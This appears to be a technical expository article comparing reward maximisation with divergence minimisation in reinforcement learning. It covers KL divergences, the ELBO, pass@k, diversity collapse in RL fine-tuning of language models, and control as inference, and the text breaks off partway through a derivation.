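# Control as divergence minimisation: agents as generative models and agents as reward maximisers

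## Policies, distributions and the divergence between them

Control as divergence minimisation describes an agent as a probability distribution over the things it might do, and training as moving that distribution towards a target distribution. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, from a robot to a program that writes text. The more usual description is that an agent picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The divergence description comes from two lines of research, control as inference and active inference, and since 2022 researchers have also used it to explain how language models are fine-tuned.

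Suppose a scoring function rates every possible story, and a million people ask an assistant for a story. Should the assistant give everyone the highest-scoring story, or should it produce a good spread of stories?

Language models tend to repeat themselves. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models with bare prompts such as "Write a story". Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words. About half featured a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias, a name some 900 times more common in these stories than in contemporary novels. Copying from the training data doesn't explain the repetition, because in the public training data of OLMo 3, one of the four models, only 3.8% of the stories used after the initial training contained any of the 11 words.

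A single model-written story may be good, and the lack of variety shows only when someone reads many of them. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) gave annotators a human-written story and asked which of two others was closer to it in narrative. When the choice was between another human's story and a model's, the annotators picked the model's 72.7% of the time. That figure comes from only 11 comparisons, but a much larger automated comparison of ten models also found that the human stories were far less alike than the models' stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models produce a sort of average narrative, which resembles individual human stories but lacks the variety among them.

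In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue for treating language models as distributions, but they grant that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best output rather than variety. They add that a full distribution is useful even then, because it lets users measure the model's uncertainty.

### States, actions and rewards

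Reinforcement learning is the study of how to improve an agent's choices by means of a numerical score. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the standard vocabulary. At each step t the agent is in a state sₜ, the situation it faces, and takes an action aₜ. A policy π(aₜ|sₜ) gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then moves to a new state with probability p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ). The whole record of states and actions, from first to last, is a trajectory τ, and its probability is a product:

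p(τ) = p(s₁) × ∏ π(aₜ|sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

The agent controls only the π factors. The others belong to the world.

A reward r(sₜ, aₜ) is a number that scores an action in a state. The expected reward of a policy is the total reward along a trajectory, averaged over the trajectories that the policy produces:

J(π) = E[∑ r(sₜ, aₜ)], with τ drawn from p(τ)

Standard reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the largest J.

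A language model, which writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words), fits this scheme easily. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action as the next token. The environment only appends the token, so the state and action determine the next state. In the simplest setup, the reward is zero until the text is complete, and then the finished text receives one score.

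The same model is also a distribution over whole texts. If it gives "The" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, and "lighthouse" a probability of 0.1 as the next, then it gives the opening "The lighthouse" a probability of 0.02. Continuing to multiply to the end of a text gives the probability of the complete text. The probabilities of whole texts also determine the next-token probabilities, as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. So "policy" and "distribution over texts" are two names for one mathematical object, and the disagreement is over what that object should look like after training.

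### Entropy and the two KL divergences

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(q) = −∑ q(x) log q(x)

The entropy of a distribution is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a uniform distribution over three outcomes has entropy log 3, about 1.10, while the distribution (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has entropy 0.11.

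Entropy describes one distribution on its own. To compare a distribution q with another distribution p, the usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(q||p) = ∑ q(x) log (q(x) / p(x))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p is the average, over outcomes drawn from q, of the log of the ratio between the outcome's probability under q and its probability under p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are equal. Swapping q and p generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

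Let p be a fixed target and q the policy being adjusted. Then KL(q||p) is the reverse KL and KL(p||q) is the forward KL. Some textbooks, including *Generative Models* (2026), also call these the exclusive and inclusive KL, respectively. The reverse KL from q to a uniform distribution over N outcomes is log N − H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of q, so rewarding a policy for its entropy amounts to penalising its divergence from uniform.

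A three-outcome example shows how much the direction of the divergence matters. Suppose only three stories exist. The first two are equally good and the third is bad, so the target distribution is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). The two candidate policies are a concentrated one, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which nearly always produces the first story, and a uniform one, which produces each story a third of the time.

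For the concentrated candidate, the reverse KL is

0.98 log(0.98/0.495) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.495) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.01) = 0.669 − 0.039 + 0 = 0.63

and the forward KL is

0.495 log(0.495/0.98) + 0.495 log(0.495/0.01) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.01) = −0.338 + 1.931 + 0 = 1.59

For the uniform candidate, the reverse KL is

2 × 0.333 log(0.333/0.495) + 0.333 log(0.333/0.01) = −0.264 + 1.169 = 0.91

and the forward KL is

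2 × 0.495 log(0.495/0.333) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.333) = 0.391 − 0.035 = 0.36

| Candidate | Probabilities | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Uniform | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

The concentrated candidate is closer to the target by reverse KL, and the uniform candidate is closer by forward KL, because the two divergences average over different distributions. Reverse KL averages over what the policy produces. The concentrated policy almost never produces the second story, so giving that story too little probability adds little to the sum, whereas the uniform policy produces the dud a third of the time, which adds a large term. Forward KL averages over the target, where the second story has a weight of 0.495 and the dud only 0.01, so underweighting the second story matters much more than overweighting the dud.

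The contrast is greatest when some probabilities are zero. If a policy gives zero probability to something the target contains, the forward KL is infinite, while the reverse KL can stay modest. The reverse KL is infinite if the policy sometimes produces something that has zero probability under the target.

People often call reverse KL "mode-seeking", because it settles on one peak of the target, and forward KL "mode-covering". This difference depends on which distributions are available. The target itself scores zero in both directions, so a search over all possible distributions would find it either way. The two directions disagreed above because the choice was limited to two poor candidates. More generally, *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) states that the directions can favour different solutions when the family of available models is not expressive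 enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cautions that the usual intuition assumes a policy with a single peak. A pretrained language model has many, in which case training with reverse KL may preserve more of what the model already had.

Language model training uses both directions of the KL divergence. Ordinary training raises the average log-probability of a body of text. Aboulalaâ shows that this is exactly minimising a forward KL with the observed text as the target, because the negative average log-probability and the KL differ only by the entropy of the data, which the model cannot change. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning uses the reverse direction when it penalises moving away from the starting model.

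### Bayes' rule and the evidence lower bound

A target distribution has to come from somewhere, and one source is Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise probabilities after an observation. Let z be something unknown and x something observed. The prior p(z) holds the probabilities before the observation, and the likelihood p(x|z) is the probability of the observation for each possible z. The rule is

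p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the revised distribution. The denominator p(x), known as the evidence, is the sum of p(x|z) p(z) over every possible z.

Suppose a program draws one of three stories with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and readers like them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. A reader reports liking the story she got. The total probability of that report, called the evidence, is 0.45 + 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.74, and dividing each term by it gives a posterior over the stories of about (0.61, 0.36, 0.03). The third story's probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.03. The first two keep their ratio of five to three because readers are equally likely to like either one.

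The sum is easy with three stories, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, which is too many to add up. One way round this is variational inference, which Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, describe as replacing a calculation with an optimisation. It starts with a manageable family of distributions and finds the member q with the smallest KL(q(z)||p(z|x)). This is a reverse KL, with the posterior as the target.

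There is an obvious snag, in that the formula contains the posterior, which is the very thing that is too hard to compute. A short derivation removes it. All averages E are taken under q. By definition,

KL(q(z)||p(z|x)) = E[log q(z)] − E[log p(z|x)]

The posterior equals p(z, x)/p(x), where p(z, x) = p(x|z) p(z). Substituting gives

KL(q(z)||p(z|x)) = E[log q(z)] − E[log p(z, x)] + log p(x)

and moving terms across gives

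log p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL(q(z)||p(z|x)), where ELBO(q) = E[log p(z, x)] − E[log q(z)]

The left-hand side does not depend on q, so changing q to raise the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. The ELBO involves only the prior, the likelihood and q, all of which are available. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds log p(x), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound.

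In the story example, when q is the prior, its ELBO is −0.545 and its divergence from the posterior is 0.244. These add up to −0.301, the logarithm of 0.74. When q is instead the true posterior, the divergence is zero and the ELBO rises to −0.301.

Splitting p(z, x) into its two factors puts the bound in a more revealing form:

ELBO(q) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z)||p(z))

The first term is larger when q favours values of z that explain the observation well, and the second penalises divergence from the prior. If a reward replaces the log-likelihood and a pretrained language model replaces the prior, the objective has the same form as the one developers commonly use for fine-tuning.

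Blei and colleagues note that variational inference generally underestimates the variance of the posterior, and they trace this to its objective. When no member of the family matches the target, reverse KL tends to favour one that is too narrow, like the concentrated candidate earlier.

### Precision and coverage: pass@k

KL divergences are hard to measure on real tasks, because the target probabilities are rarely known. Where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and much of mathematics, researchers often use a cruder measure called pass@k: the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

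pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. One model always solves the first and never the second, while another solves each half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With ten attempts per problem, the first model still scores 0.5, but the second scores 0.999. So pass@1 measures precision, and pass@k with a large k measures coverage, which is how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

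In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's early programming model Codex on 164 problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample each (pass@1) and 70.2% with 100 (pass@100). One problem had a success rate of 0.005 per attempt, which gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature. Raising it flattens the next-token probabilities. For a mid-sized model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a flatter distribution gives more varied samples and only one of them has to be right.

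In practice p is unknown. Chen and colleagues therefore draw n samples for each problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This estimator avoids the bias of substituting c/n into the simpler formula. Pass@k is only a partial measure of spread, because a model that gives the same correct proof every time scores perfectly at every k, and because it can't be computed for stories, which have no checker.

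### The two framings

When an agent is treated as a reward maximiser, its policy is a decision rule. The designer supplies a reward function, and the best policy has the highest expected reward. The rule may assign probabilities to choices, but these are a means of choosing well, so a rule that always makes the same choice is acceptable if that choice has the highest expected reward.

In the second framing, the policy is a generative model, and the spread of its distribution is meant to be correct. The designer supplies a target distribution and a divergence, and the best policy is the one closest to the target. The target can still depend on a reward function. In Levine's account, the reward and the environment's dynamics together define it. Korbak and colleagues stress that this framing splits the work into two steps, first specifying the desired distribution and then approximating it.

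The three stories show how the two framings can rate the same policy differently. If each good story has a reward of 1 and the dud has a reward of 0, the target (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) has an expected reward of 0.99. The concentrated policy, which assigns 98% probability to the first story, has the same expected reward, so the two are equally good under reward maximisation. Under divergence minimisation, the concentrated policy is worse, because its divergence from the target is 0.63 or 1.59, depending on the direction.

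## What maximising expected reward does to a distribution

In the three-story example, a policy that nearly always told the first story had the same expected reward as the target, which gave two good stories equal weight. The reason lies in how expected reward adds up. Let π(x) be the probability of a finished output x, and r(x) its reward. Then

J(π) = ∑ π(x) r(x)

J is linear in the probabilities because it multiplies each one by a fixed reward and adds the results. Moving an amount ε of probability from output y to output x therefore changes J by ε(r(x) − r(y)), however much probability x already has. By contrast, the logarithms in entropy and KL divergence terms penalise each further shift towards one output more than the last.

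Expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards for each output, so it can't exceed the highest reward. Whenever a best output exists, a policy that always produces it reaches that limit, so a completely collapsed policy is among those that maximise expected reward.

### A single best output

Suppose the three stories have rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two has an expected reward of 0.995, and one that always produces the first has an expected reward of 1. Any probability on the second story lowers the expected reward, so complete collapse onto the first is the only optimum, even if readers would barely notice a difference in quality. A single optimum like this is common when the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which texts people prefer, because two texts rarely get exactly the same score.

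Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from two more familiar problems. The first is poor exploration, where an agent never tries the best options. Even if training sampled uniformly from all possible texts, the optimum would still put all the probability on the best one. The second is a misspecified reward. They argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, we still wouldn't want a language model to produce only the top-scoring text.

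The point about exploration is hard to dispute because it concerns where the maximum lies, not how a search reaches it. The point about rewards assumes that a perfect reward scores texts one at a time. But someone who wants variety has a preference about collections of texts, which no score for individual texts can express. A defender of reward maximisation can therefore reply that the reward was misspecified after all.

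### When several outputs tie

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to train models on mathematics and programming. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer. If a problem has many correct answers, every policy that produces only correct ones has an expected reward of 1.

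*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, of which only the first three are correct. The starting model assigns the five outputs probabilities of (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25). Removing the wrong outputs and rescaling gives the filtered distribution, (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), which keeps the relative probabilities of the correct outputs. This distribution has an expected reward of 1, but so does every other policy that gives only correct outputs, including one that always gives the first.

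Korbak and colleagues describe the model that maximises expected reward as having minimal entropy. When several answers tie for the highest reward, that model is only one of many optima. Another spreads its probability evenly over every correct answer.

Expected reward is flat only among policies that make no mistakes. One of Dymetman's candidates is close to the filtered distribution but puts 7% of its probability on wrong outputs. Another, (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), is mostly collapsed but wrong only 2% of the time. The collapsed candidate has the higher expected reward, 0.98 against 0.93. Expected reward doesn't measure variety, so even a small gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety.

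### Why learning collapses anyway

If the objective is flat, collapse must come from the way the policy moves towards the maximum. Sinha, Elango and Liu study this in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a simplified setting where the policy makes a single choice among outcomes. The policy has an adjustable score zᵢ, called a logit, for each outcome i, and chooses that outcome with probability pᵢ proportional to exp(zᵢ).

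Training follows the gradient, which means it changes each logit in proportion to the effect of that logit on J. Raising zᵢ increases pᵢ and takes probability from everything else in proportion, so

dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. The difference rᵢ − r̄ is known as the advantage of outcome i, written aᵢ. Since log(pᵢ/pⱼ) equals zᵢ − zⱼ, the ratio of any two outcomes changes according to

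d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The trouble comes from the probabilities on the right-hand side. With right-or-wrong rewards, every correct outcome has the same advantage, 1 minus the current accuracy, so for two correct outcomes the equation becomes

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (pᵢ − pⱼ)(1 − accuracy)

If three outcomes have probabilities (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and the first two are correct, accuracy is 0.6. The first logit rises at a rate of 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16 and the second at 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08. Both answers are equally good, but the more probable one gains faster, and its lead then makes it gain even faster relative to the other.

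Sinha and colleagues describe the resulting divergence as exponential, but for ties it is slower. The error rate (1 − accuracy) is a factor in the divergence, and it shrinks as the policy improves. In this idealised model it eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so the ratio still grows without limit, but only as a power of t.

They also say that collapse occurs whatever the optimisation algorithm, but when outcomes tie for the highest reward, whether variety survives depends on the algorithm. The natural policy gradient adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the distribution. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives its update, which for a single choice multiplies each probability by exp(ηr), where η is the step size, and then rescales. Two correct outcomes get the same multiplier, so their ratio never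 changes. In the example above, (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) tends to (2/3, 1/3, 0), which is the filtered distribution. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (2024) proves more generally that a related method converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting one, in a KL sense. Variety survives here even though the objective is the same, but if one outcome were uniquely best, the distribution would collapse onto it, because that outcome would always have the largest multiplier.

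Language models usually learn from samples rather than exact gradients, and sampling also helps concentrate the distribution on fewer outputs. The widely used method group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws a group of answers to each prompt, scores each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, ran GRPO without a KL penalty on a toy problem with 20 outputs, three of them correct. When the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the policy collapsed onto the most likely one in all five runs. When they started equal, it still collapsed in all five, onto one output in three runs and onto each of the other two once. An output that happened to appear more often in an early group got a larger update, became more likely to appear again, and eventually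 displaced the rest. Once an output's probability is far below one divided by the group size, it rarely appears in a sample and has little chance of recovering.

Chance can reduce variety even after the policy stops making mistakes. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, analyse a simpler method that rewards each correct path through a network with 1 and subtracts no average. At 100% accuracy every sampled path earns the same reward, and each update favours whichever path the model happened to draw. These pushes cancel on average in the logits. But the divergence from an even spread is a convex function of the logits, so random pushes in either direction raise it on average. (GRPO avoids this particular effect, because its updates are zero when every answer in a group is correct.)

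Wang and colleagues confirmed the decline by training a small transformer, the type of neural network used for language models, to find paths through a network of 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100% training accuracy but ended up producing only one path for each pair of endpoints, and its accuracy on new pairs fell as variety ran out. They also tested Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action instead of adjusting probabilities directly. When they rewarded individual steps as well as reaching the goal, equally good steps ended up with equal scores and the model kept its variety. With a reward only for the complete path, however, Q-learning's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

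### Dividing the reward by the probability

The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose is inverse probability scaling. It replaces the reward r(o) of an outcome o with r(o)/p(o), so that rare outcomes earn more when they appear. The probability in the denominator cancels the one that made popular outcomes grow faster, and the dynamics become

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢR

where R is the sum of the rewards of all outcomes. In the earlier example, with rewards (1, 1, 0) and R = 2, the first logit now rises at 0.2 and the second at 0.6, so the less likely correct answer catches up. The policy comes to rest when pᵢ = rᵢ/R, with each outcome's probability proportional to its reward.

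This is no longer reward maximisation in the ordinary sense, because the expected scaled reward, ∑ p(o) r(o)/p(o), equals the constant R. The algorithm has something to maximise only because it holds the denominator fixed while computing each update. Sinha and colleagues prove convergence using a quantity that falls during training and equals, up to a constant, the forward KL from the reward-proportional distribution to the policy. Their correction to reward maximisation is therefore a form of divergence minimisation.

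The target is also debatable, because it can give most of the probability to mediocre outcomes. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and a thousand others have 0.1 each, the thousand together get about 99% of the probability. This doesn't happen with right-or-wrong rewards, because wrong answers get no probability.

When applied to GRPO, the method estimates p(o) by counting how often each outcome appears in the sampled group. Sinha and colleagues first tried it on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Ordinary GRPO found both early in training but ended up going almost entirely to the one with 35 paths. The scaled version kept visiting both, although it still settled on a few paths to each.

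They then trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model from Google, on puzzles with several valid answers, and measured the share of valid answers that appeared in its samples. Inverse scaling raised this share from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional block structures, and from 9.5% to 61% for logical expressions. In a drug-design task with a budget of 10,000 evaluations, it found 1,580 distinct molecules above a strict quality threshold, compared with 418 for REINVENT, an established method.

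These gains are large, but they don't test the theory in its pure form, because the baselines included entropy bonuses or penalties for leaving the starting model. The results also depend on the group size and the lower limit on estimated probabilities. On the causal graphs, varying these settings changed the share of valid answers found from 18% to 44%. A more basic problem arises when every answer in a group is a different long text. Counting then gives each the same estimated probability, so the scaling changes nothing unless someone first sorts the texts into kinds.

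### What happens to language models

Korbak and colleagues list early cases of collapse from papers published between 2017 and 2021, in translation, summarisation, story generation, video captioning, dialogue, code generation and attempts to remove bias from language models. Maximising reward made the output less varied and less fluent. The loss of variety fits their argument well, but the drop in fluency may have had another cause, since a reward that tracked quality properly would have scored garbled text low.

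Later work with automatic checkers gives a cleaner test. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, including versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics and science test called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On 30 competition problems from AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

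Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO without the KL term on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 as percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
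| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by 5.2 points. Most of that fall came after step 150, when pass@1 was barely improving. Results early in training are more mixed than the paper's summary that base models consistently do better at large k. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the new problems, and all six exceeded it on MATH500, an easier test.

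Yue and colleagues tested whether trained models have lower coverage only because their sampling is less random. They raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its coverage improved a little but stayed below the base model's. They also checked whether the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses by reading its reasoning on the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems.

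Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training made existing solutions more likely without creating new reasoning abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the training created no new abilities. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts. If its true success rate is about 1/8, its pass@256 is already practically 1, so further training on that problem can't raise the score and may still concentrate the model on fewer solutions. The average score can therefore fall even when the model improves on some hard problems, because losses on others outweigh the gains.

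*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares the correct answers among eight samples from a Qwen 2.5 model to measure the variety that pass@k misses. After GRPO training, a score for the variety of equations fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on GSM8K and from 0.42 to 0.32 on MATH500. That score and two other measures of variety fell on all six tests. These results are weaker evidence about reward maximisation alone, because GRPO often includes a KL penalty, which can itself leave a model collapsed.

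### The case for maximising reward

Losing variety matters little to someone who needs one good answer. A chess program needs only one move per turn, so always playing the best move in a given position is no defect. On MATH500, 450 steps of training raised the pass@1 of Yue and colleagues' model from 34.5% to 76.3%, while pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 95.4%. A student who asks each question once would have good reason to prefer the trained model.

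Where people do want variety, a designer can reward sets of outputs instead of single ones. Suppose a policy tells the first good story with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Draw two stories independently and let the reward be the number of different stories in the pair. Its expected value is

1 + 2p(1 − p)

This is 1 for a collapsed policy and reaches its maximum of 1.5 at an even split, p = 1/2. The objective is no longer linear in the probabilities of individual stories.

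Expected reward is still linear in the probabilities of whole sets, so an agent that could choose both stories together would earn 2 by always handing over the same pair. The even split above was optimal only because the two draws were independent. Always handing over the same pair is fine if each reader wants two different stories, but it won't produce variety across a million readers unless the reward covers all million stories at once.

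Pass@k can serve as a reward over sets of answers. For a single problem, it depends only on the total probability of all correct answers, so it still doesn't favour one correct answer over another. It does change the balance between problems, because pass@k has little room to improve on problems the model already solves often.

Lochab and colleagues tested training on a pass@k reward, using three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five mathematics tests. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised average pass@64 by about 0.2 to 3 points but lowered pass@1 by about 5 to 7. Their own method penalises the forward KL from a uniform distribution over correct answers to the policy's distribution over them. It raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points and changed pass@1 by −2.0 to +0.2 points.

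## Planning as inference: acting as if success had been observed

Expected reward has no term for how widely a policy spreads probability across actions, so anyone who wants that spread has to add a term for it. In control as inference, the spread follows from Bayes' rule.

Suppose a man picks one of four routes to the station at random each morning, and the quicker routes make him more likely to catch his train. If he catches it one day, Bayes' rule gives most of the probability to his having taken a quick route and a little to his having taken a slow one. Control as inference applies the same reasoning to planning by assuming that the agent has already succeeded, inferring which actions probably led to that success, and using the resulting distribution as the policy.

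### Origins

Control shares much of its mathematics with estimation, the task of working out hidden quantities from noisy measurements. As Levine recounts, Rudolf Kalman described in 1960 how an algorithm for smoothing noisy data could also solve control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. According to *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, Cooper and Shachter later replaced the reward with an invented random variable, so that maximising reward became maximising the likelihood of a desired observation. Toussaint and Storkey extended this approach in 2006 to tasks with no fixed end. Their method still produces the ordinary reward-maximising policy, so treating control as inference doesn't by itself preserve variety, which comes from a particular way of turning rewards into probabilities.

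Todorov and Kappen arrived at that conversion by changing the penalty on control. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) considers a system with passive dynamics, which is how it behaves if nobody intervenes. The controller can change the probabilities of what happens next, but is penalised by the KL divergence between the controlled and the passive probabilities. The Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it, normally contains a maximum that makes it nonlinear. With Todorov's penalty, the equation becomes linear in the exponentials of the values. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2005) gives a similar transformation for a class of noisy systems in continuous time, and uses it to estimate the best control by simulating random paths.

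Todorov showed in 2008 that solving his Bellman equation amounts to an inference calculation. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, then wrote the cost of a plan as a single KL divergence. The best behaviour is the passive behaviour multiplied by exp(−cost) and rescaled to sum to one. It avoids costly states while departing from the passive behaviour as little as possible.

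In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues started from the reverse problem of inferring people's goals from their behaviour. They modelled people as more likely to choose better courses of action, but not certain to choose the best. The name "maximum-entropy reinforcement learning" goes back to this work. Toussaint reached the same framework in 2009 through planning by message passing, and Levine's 2018 tutorial combined these approaches in one derivation.

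### The optimality variable

The derivation is simplest in a deterministic environment, where each action in each state has one certain result. Suppose the walk to the station has two steps. The man first crosses either the bridge (reward −1) or the park (reward −2). From the bridge he continues through the market (−3) or along the canal (−4). From the park he takes a lane (−1) or climbs a hill (−4). The best route is through the park and then the lane, with a total reward of −3, even though crossing the park has a lower reward than crossing the bridge.

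For each step t, Levine adds a yes-or-no variable Oₜ, the optimality variable. It corresponds to nothing in the world. Its only job is to carry the reward into a probability model:

p(Oₜ = yes | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)/β)

Here β is the temperature, which sets how sharply the probability falls as the reward gets worse. The rewards must be zero or negative, because a positive reward would give a probability above one. At β = 1, the probability of success is 0.37 for the bridge and 0.14 for the park.

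The probability of success at every step is the product of these factors, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. So if R(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory τ, the trajectory succeeds throughout with probability exp(R(τ)/β). Suppose the man chooses each action at random, which makes all four routes equally likely beforehand. After conditioning on success at both steps, Bayes' rule gives

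p(τ | success) = exp(R(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)/β) over all possible trajectories. This is the target distribution.

### Passing messages backwards

Listing every trajectory is easy with four routes and hopeless with a hundred steps. The usual shortcut starts at the end and works back. Let m(s) be the probability of success at every remaining step from state s, and let m(s, a) be the same probability when the agent takes action a first. After the last step nothing can fail, so m equals 1. For every earlier step,

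m(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/β) × m(s′)

m(s) = ∑ p(a|s) m(s, a)

where s′ is the state that follows, p(a|s) is the probability of the action before anything is known about success, and the sum runs over actions. These quantities are the backward messages. Bayes' rule then gives the policy:

π(a|s) = p(a|s) m(s, a) / m(s)

Levine assumes that the action prior p(a|s) is uniform and drops it. If every state has the same number of actions, dropping the prior only rescales the messages and does not change the policy.

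Logarithms make the result look like ordinary control. Define Q(s, a) = β log m(s, a) and V(s) = β log m(s). The equations become

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = β log ∑ exp(Q(s, a)/β)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

At β = 1 the value is V = log ∑ exp Q, and the policy is exp(Q − V). These are the soft Bellman equations. The ordinary Bellman equation defines Q in the same way, but its value is V(s) = max Q(s, a). The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth approximation to the maximum, and it is close when the gaps between the actions' Q-values are large relative to β, because the largest term then dominates.

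At β = 1, the walker's soft value after the park is log(e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴) = −0.95, and after the bridge it is log(e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) = −2.69. Adding the first step's rewards gives Q = −2.95 for the park and −3.69 for the bridge. The soft value at the start is therefore −2.56, and the walker crosses the park with probability exp(−2.95 + 2.56), about 0.68. At β = 0.25, the soft values are within 0.005 of the ordinary ones, and he crosses the park 98% of the time.

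| Route | Total reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park, then lane | −3 | 0.644 | 0.982 |
| Bridge, then market | −4 | 0.237 | 0.018 |
| Bridge, then canal | −5 | 0.087 | 0.0003 |
| Park, then hill | −6 | 0.032 | 0.000006 |

Each extra unit of cost divides a route's probability by e (about 2.7) at β = 1 and by e⁴ (about 55) at β = 0.25.

A popular exploration heuristic looks almost the same, but it computes ordinary values with the hard maximum and then samples actions in proportion to exp(Q/β). For the walker at β = 1, this gives the park a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.68, and the probabilities of whole routes are no longer proportional to exp(R/β). Levine points out that this heuristic doesn't optimise the maximum-entropy objective, because its values don't account for the randomness of later choices.

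### Reward plus entropy

Which objective does the inferred policy maximise? Let q(τ) be the probability of a trajectory under some policy π. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, this is just the product of the action probabilities π(aₜ|sₜ). Averaging under q, the divergence from the target is

KL(q(τ)||p(τ | success)) = E[log q(τ)] − E[R(τ)]/β + log Z

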